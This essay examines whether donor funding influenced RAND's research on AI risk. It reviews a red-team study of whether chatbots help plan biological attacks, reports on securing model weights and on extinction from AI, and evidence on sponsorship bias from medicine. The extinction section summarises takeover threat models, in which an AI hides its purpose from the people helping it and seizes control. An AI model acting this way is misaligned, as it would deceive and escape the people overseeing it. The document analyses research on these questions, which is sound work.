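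In July 2026, RAND's *Leadership* listed the priorities of RAND's advisory board for social and economic policy, including housing, routes into the middle class, school instruction and new technology in health care. The list doesn't include AI bias or the effect of AI on jobs, which would both fit naturally. But it is a short list for a volunteer board, and RAND may study these topics without making them a priority.

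The October 2025 layoffs are no better evidence, because the published job titles don't show which subjects people worked on. Federal agencies also pay for much of RAND's social research, so a decline in work on bias after January 2025 could easily have come from the Trump administration's priorities rather than a donor's. No public record shows that any particular RAND project on AI's present harms lost staff or money to research on catastrophic risks.

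## Whether RAND's conclusions followed its donors' views

If donors had swayed RAND's conclusions, its donor-funded reports on AI would agree with the donors' views more often than the evidence warrants. It is fairly easy to check how often they agree, but much harder to judge what the evidence warrants, because much of this research concerns disasters that have never happened.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published predictions about particular RAND studies, but its grants show that it worried about pandemics and catastrophes caused by AI. A finding suits such a funder if it makes these dangers look more serious or the funder's remedies look more useful. Here, "unwelcome" means only that a finding weakens the case for the funder's program, since people who fear a catastrophe should be glad to learn that it is less likely.

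### How RAND reviews a report

RAND applies its 2022 research standards when a project starts, while the work is under way, and when the team has a draft. Under the standards, teams should start from well-formulated questions, include the full range of scientific and policy views, and make recommendations that follow from the findings. The standards don't specify how many reviewers a report needs, who chooses them, or who can stop publication.

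One report's acknowledgments give a fuller picture. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested whether AI chatbots help people plan such attacks. RAND had published the study's method in 2023, after a quality assurance manager gave it a final management review. The results then went through several more stages:

1. The director and two associate directors of a RAND research program reviewed the report and oversaw quality assurance.
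2. Three peer reviewers commented on it, and a terrorism scholar, Bruce Hoffman, gave a further detailed review.
3. The acting associate director of RAND's national security division carried out the final management review.
4. A quality assurance manager in the Global and Emerging Risks division coordinated the end of the process, and the division's head, Jim Mitre, reviewed the document too.

A manager who conducts a "final management review" can presumably hold a report back, though the standards don't state this explicitly. Mitre's division relied on gifts for much of its AI work, so some people involved late in the process had a reason to please donors as well as to protect RAND's reputation with the government.

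Most of the four experts in the second stage had ties to RAND, though all may have been excellent reviewers. Three held RAND positions, two of them as adjuncts. The fourth, James Michael Gilmore, had once run weapons testing for the Pentagon and was an adjunct at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

Such reviewers can catch weak statistics, missing evidence and recommendations that don't follow from the results, but they don't catch everything. The published report gives 36 biological attacks out of 209,706 terrorist attacks as 0.0001 percent, when the correct figure is about 0.017 percent. The error makes biological terrorism look roughly 170 times rarer than it was. That would not help a donor worried about such attacks, so it looks like an ordinary mistake that a long list of reviewers missed.

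Review is much less effective against bias that enters before anyone writes a draft. Reviewers can't make up for studies that nobody commissioned, and they may not notice an assumption that everyone in the field shares. A reviewer of one report also doesn't see which other reports RAND chose to publicize.

### The 2024 test of chatbots and biological attacks

Mouton and colleagues asked whether a large language model gave people planning a biological attack a real advantage over using the internet alone. RAND paid for the study with gifts and income from its operations. The 45 participants, 27 from RAND and 18 from the research firm Gryphon Scientific, worked in 15 teams of three.

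Twelve of the teams formed the main experiment. Each of four fictional scenarios had one team with only internet access and two teams that also had a chatbot, with each of the two using a different one. The researchers assigned the teams at random. Every team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

Eight judges, four with expertise in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave initial scores, argued about them over two days and then gave final ones. Two judges worked at RAND and two were affiliated with Gryphon, so half of them came from the organizations that supplied the teams. The researchers combined the two kinds of score into one:

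viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

An attack would need both parts to work, so the formula is a geometric mean, which penalizes lopsided plans. A plan that scores 3 on both counts gets a 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets about 2.2.

| Access | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | — | — |
| Internet and chatbot A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
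| Internet and chatbot B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both chatbots combined | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the chatbots made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and these are all well above that. No team, with or without a chatbot, produced a plan the judges considered satisfactory. Chatbot A refused many detailed questions, and some teams using chatbot B lost time checking its answers.

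Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Three extra teams, all with chatbots, worked on one of the scenarios. Two that knew little about biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25, while a team of chatbot specialists scored 5.24, the highest of all. But the specialists owed their score mainly to careful reading of published research. Their plan also did not go through the full round of judging, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

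This finding was unwelcome for a funder worried about AI and biological weapons, but it was also fairly weak. The experiment could detect a difference of about one point on the scale, and the researchers estimated that they would need ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22. They could easily have missed a modest advantage from the chatbots. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, given such limitations, policymakers should treat the results as a guide to future research and not as conclusive.

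The report's first key finding was nonetheless that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond" the models' abilities. Failing to find a difference among 12 teams can't support a claim that strong, although the report's conclusion also says that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk." If RAND's reviewers let an overstatement through, it downplayed the risk that concerned the donor.

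The findings apply only to models available in the summer of 2023, which are now far out of date, but they are still useful as evidence about RAND's independence. The acknowledgments thank Matheny for emphasizing the importance of research on AI and biological risks, and Alstott for overseeing the group of projects that included the study. Both men had warned the Senate about AI and biological weapons in 2023. They helped make the subject a priority at RAND, and the researchers then published a result that did not support the two men's warnings.

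### Securing model weights

In spring, RAND (2024) published its final report on how AI companies could prevent theft of their most capable models' weights. Gifts funded the work, which the Meselson Center carried out. The researchers interviewed 32 experts and studied academic, commercial and government sources on past attacks.

"Securing AI Model Weights" lists 38 ways to steal weights. A method was included only if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, most of the experts who commented on it supported including it, or several experts testified that secret cases existed. With the experts' help, the researchers scored each method's feasibility from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker. They then described five security levels, each meant to withstand one class.

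The main finding fit the funder's views. The report concludes that companies cannot currently protect internet-connected models against the most capable state attackers, and that the necessary measures might take around five years to develop. It urges companies to start developing these measures early and, in the meantime, to reduce the number of people with access to the weights.

The scores are much weaker evidence than the measurements in the red-team study. They are rough summaries of expert opinion, and the researchers called them a "center of mass" because some experts gave only ranges or comments. The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers, the subject of the report's most alarming conclusion. Fourteen of the 32 experts worked at frontier AI companies, and four more used to. They knew the systems well, but their companies also had an interest in what officials might come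 to expect of them.

The report allows for the view that the danger is exaggerated. It notes a "lively debate" about how far companies need to secure different models, "if at all," and presents its security levels as options for models that someone has already decided to protect. One of its two peer reviewers, Michael Vermeer of RAND, later wrote skeptically about AI and human extinction. The other was Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security.

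The acknowledgments also contain the closest public link between the funder and the text of a RAND report on AI. RAND thanks 11 people for contributing to the "editing, reviewing, and strategic thinking," including Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president. The report doesn't give his affiliation or describe what he did, so he may have made a few useful comments or helped to shape the argument. Nothing in the acknowledgments suggests that he could approve or block anything.

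Even so, a co-founder of a major donor had some part in preparing the report, and he had a close family tie to a company that its recommendations would affect. This may not have broken any rule, since RAND's standards encourage teams to consult people with a stake in their research. RAND could have avoided much of the doubt by listing his affiliations, as it did for Wallin.

### Five researchers and a study for Homeland Security

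RAND's staff did not agree about AI risk. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a question-and-answer piece RAND sent to newsletter readers in March, quotes five researchers from a panel discussion. Boudreaux described slow-moving harms, and Welburn worried about inequality. Nidhi Kalra said AI troubled her less than climate change, nuclear war and rising income inequality. Her concern about AI was that people would no longer be able to tell fact from fiction. Edward Geist feared that AI would be "an amplifier for human stupidity."

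Alstott's views were the closest to the funder's. He worried about the return of smallpox and thought AI "could close the knowledge gap" that had held back people who wanted to make biological weapons. RAND circulated the remark less than seven weeks after its newsletter featured the red-team study. He was talking about what AI might do, so the finding about 2023 models didn't contradict him, but it doesn't seem to have reassured him much.

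*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) is the closest government-funded comparison. The Department of Homeland Security paid RAND to assess AI alongside five other threats, as Congress had required. Three of the other four panelists, Kalra, Geist and Boudreaux, helped write the report, and Kalra and Emily Lathrop handled the AI part.

The researchers drew on existing evidence about the likelihood and consequences of each threat, and could quantify the likelihood of some. An asteroid big enough to devastate the whole planet strikes about once in 10 million years, and a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%. The researchers gave no number for AI. They called the likelihood of a catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and found little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling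 to assess it.

Some of this study fits the views of a funder worried about AI. It describes AI as something that could worsen nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and it lists pausing AI development until safety protocols exist as one option for reducing the risk. But the researchers did not endorse the view that a catastrophe is likely, and their assessment of the evidence counts against holding that view with confidence.

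The same test should be applied to the finding with the government as the donor. There is no sign that the department wanted a particular answer about AI. But the study recommends expanding federally funded research, which would benefit both RAND and the study's sponsor, the department's Science and Technology Directorate. Several department officials also advised on the analysis, according to the acknowledgments. If Karnofsky's involvement is a concern, so is theirs, though the report names their department and the public knows that it paid.

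The researchers' own views could explain the difference in tone just as well as the funding could. Kalra ranked AI below other dangers and helped write the government's chapter on AI, while Alstott feared AI-enabled pandemics and oversaw donor-funded work on them. The two lines of work were not fully separate, since Willis and colleagues thank Matheny for his advice, and Alstott and Nevo for introductions to other scholars.

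### Whether AI could kill everyone

Vermeer proposed his 2025 project on human extinction himself. He wrote in Scientific American that the team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started as skeptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The article doesn't identify the project's funder.

The team asked only whether an AI could destroy humanity, not whether it would want to. They examined three routes: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. They found disease a plausible route, but even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but deliberately producing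 far stronger greenhouse gases on a vast scale could.

To cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that goal, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help it while hiding its purpose, and be able to keep operating without people. The team thought it plausible that somebody could build such a system, perhaps by accident. This partly contradicted their hypothesis, and Vermeer wrote that it was "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone one day.

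He nevertheless opposed shutting AI development down, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He favored AI safety research, partly because it would also reduce smaller and more certain harms. These conclusions were a mixed result for Open Philanthropy, because they made the worst outcome look remote but supported the kind of research it funds.

Some people who worry about AI disliked RAND's conclusion. The Existential Risk Observatory called it "vastly overconfident" in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The group argued that an AI could take control without killing most people first. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the population. Once in control, the group argued, an AI could take as long as it liked to cause extinction. One commenter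 replied that RAND's team had deliberately limited itself to methods of killing everyone.

The Observatory's objection is strong, because the team's question left out the route to extinction that many AI researchers fear most. That framing also worked against the donor's outlook. RAND let a self-described skeptic choose the hypothesis for a study of human extinction from AI, and he chose one that made the danger easier to doubt.

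### The biological papers of 2025 and 2026

In the most alarming paper in the group, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that companies' safety assessments gave false reassurance because they relied too heavily on the idea that making biological weapons takes hands-on knowledge that can't be put into words. RAND's summary doesn't name a funder, but the paper came from CAST, so donors may well have paid for at least part of it.

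The researchers drew on historical cases in which people had completed difficult technical projects from written information. They then asked three 2024 models, made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, about a laboratory task as a test case. They judged the models' guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide motivated users toward biological weapons.

That result suited the funder, but the study's design can't fully support the claim in its title. To show that models increase the risk, the researchers would need to compare people who had a model with people who didn't. Mouton and colleagues made that comparison, but only for planning and with older models. Brent and McKelvey judged what the models wrote, not whether novices could use it in a laboratory. The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because a model can give accurate instructions without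 adding much to what a determined person could find elsewhere.

Brent and McKelvey posted a version of the paper in June, and RAND published its own on December 31, 2025. RAND put it in a series for "perspectives on timely policy issues," separate from its research reports. A careful reader would take that as a sign that the paper is partly an argument, but someone who sees only the title probably wouldn't realize this.

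In an outside review, Hooker, of the AI company Cohere's research lab, and colleagues were much less alarmed. They found that studies of AI and biological risk were new, often speculative and limited in method, and that current models posed no immediate risk. Cohere sells language models, so it had at least as much reason to welcome this finding as RAND's donors had to welcome the alarming one.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (June 2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues tested whether seven AI agents could choose and operate specialized software for biological research. The agents managed the first steps, which could make such software easier to use for people without training. The researchers recommended targeted tests of whether agents can also design things with the software. RAND released the report after its quality review.

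The finding suits a funder that pays for tests of AI systems. The work also resembles what donors support through Canary, but the resemblance doesn't establish who paid for it. The claim is at least cautious, since managing "initial interactions" with a tool is far from making a weapon, and the researchers left the larger question open.

Another 2026 report, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar), has less to do with how dangerous AI is. It advised decision-makers to concentrate on promising approaches that don't need the federal government, and suggested disclosure programs and legal safe harbors for researchers. The safe harbors resemble one of Alstott's recommendations to the Senate in 2023, but he had mostly asked for federal rules. The shift away from federal rules may have more to do with the politics of 2026 than with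 any donor.

### Findings and recommendations

Sorting these seven studies by their findings gives a mixed picture. Their recommendations are much more alike.

| Study | Who paid | Did the finding suit a funder worried about AI? | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Gifts and RAND's own income | No | Keep watching new models; run larger tests |
| RAND on model weights, 2024 | Gifts | Yes | Much stronger security at AI companies |
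| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | Homeland Security | Partly | More federally funded research |
| Vermeer's team in Scientific American, 2025 | Not established | Partly | No shutdown; invest in safety research |
| Brent and McKelvey, 2025 | Not established; possibly donors | Yes | Better tests and broader safeguards |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | Not established; possibly donors | Yes | Targeted tests of AI agents |
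| Romanosky and colleagues, 2026 | Not established | Little bearing on it | Disclosure programs; safe harbors for researchers |

None of the seven papers mainly advises less testing, weaker security or less research on AI risk. Mouton and colleagues found no advantage from chatbots but still called for regular testing with more teams, scenarios and models. Their argument is sound, since the models were improving quickly and the study was small. But by that reasoning, reassuring and alarming results both justify more testing.

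Researchers in almost every field recommend more research, and the government-funded study did too, so the pattern isn't specific evidence of donor influence. But it does show where a donor-funded program would be slow to correct itself. RAND could repeatedly report that dangers were smaller than people feared without ever concluding that the program should shrink. Publishing a finding that the tests weren't worth their cost would test RAND's independence more than publishing the red-team result did.

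### What an unwelcome finding proves

The red-team study shows that RAND could publish a result its main AI donor had reason to dislike. RAND's evaluation of the Gates Foundation's teaching program had shown the same for another donor. Open Philanthropy did not visibly punish RAND, and it gave $6 million to Alstott's center seven months later. Its other 2024 gifts are weaker evidence of tolerance, since Good Ventures had probably promised some of that money before the study came out. Such a promise would also have made the study less risky for RAND.

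One finding unwelcome to the donor doesn't rule out influence on the other findings. Researchers may be franker about a measured result, which anyone can check against the data, than about a forecast or a summary of expert opinion. The least welcome finding came from the only one of the seven studies that randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. The findings that suited the donor relied more on interviews, case studies, or tests of models without a comparison group of people. That pattern fits a bias in work that leaves more room for judgment, but seven studies are far too few to establish one. The models also improved between 2023 and 2026, which may explain some of the difference.

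A study's framing can determine much of its conclusion. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) reported on a series of exercises about the "day after" artificial general intelligence, built around a scenario called Viral Uplift. They proposed better monitoring of AI's spread, better biological surveillance and stronger intelligence work. An exercise like this can reveal gaps in a government's preparations, but it can't show how likely the crisis is, because the organizers assume it has happened.

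RAND does not consistently favor alarming work in its publicity. Its newsletter of January 25, 2024, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, led with the red-team study. A May newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure*, led with the report on model weights, and one in October led with the government-funded assessment. When CAST introduced itself to readers in late 2025, RAND promoted an article on why AI probably won't cause the next big war, and used the headline to tell readers not to lose sleep.

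RAND's year-end publicity was less balanced. The summary of its 2024 annual report featured the security framework but not the red-team study, though this proves little because the summary had only three highlights. People sympathetic to the donor's outlook also helped spread the unwelcome result. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who had shared earlier claims about the danger posted *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* because they thought it important to "boost this negative result."

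This evidence leaves out studies that RAND never finished or released. A donor-funded project that found nothing might end with an unpublished memo. RAND published the red-team study's method before its results, which made the results harder to withhold because readers expected them. If RAND did the same for every test of an AI system, outsiders could count how many led to published results.

### Evidence from medicine

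The best measurements of how funding affects findings come from medicine. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated the Cochrane review of industry sponsorship, combining 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report results favorable to the treatment and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions. If 60 of every 100 other studies reached favorable conclusions, about 80 of every 100 company-funded ones would.

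The company-funded studies scored no worse on the usual measures of quality, and they did better at keeping participants and researchers unaware of who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. This is a concern for any organization that relies on quality review to protect its independence, because reviewers can approve every step of a trial without noticing that the sponsor chose a weak rival treatment for comparison.

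Applying the 1.34 to RAND would be wrong because a drug company sells the product under study, often designs the trial and may control the data. Coefficient Giving has no product to sell and, judging by the published terms of its discretionary gifts, no such control over RAND's studies. Moskovitz's former stake in Anthropic was a financial interest, but most of the RAND studies here would have had at most an indirect effect on its value.

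A philanthropy has beliefs, a reputation and years of past grants to justify. It may hold those beliefs more sincerely than a company holds its view of a drug, which makes it easier for researchers to share them. Drug trials also measure outcomes such as deaths and recoveries, and regulators often inspect the results. Studies of future AI catastrophes have few such outcomes to measure, so a shared assumption can go unchallenged for longer. Funding could bias these studies less than it biases drug trials because the donor has less control, or more because the evidence is harder to check.

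Research on think tanks doesn't settle whether RAND's conclusions followed its donors' views. Egeland and Pelopidas heard about the fear of losing grants, but interviews can't show how often that fear changes a conclusion. A researcher would need about 80 donor-funded studies and 80 comparable ones with other funding to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the medical example (60% against 80%) at the usual 5% significance threshold. RAND probably hasn't published that many AI studies with a clear enough finding to count, so even a bias that large could go undetected in its public record.
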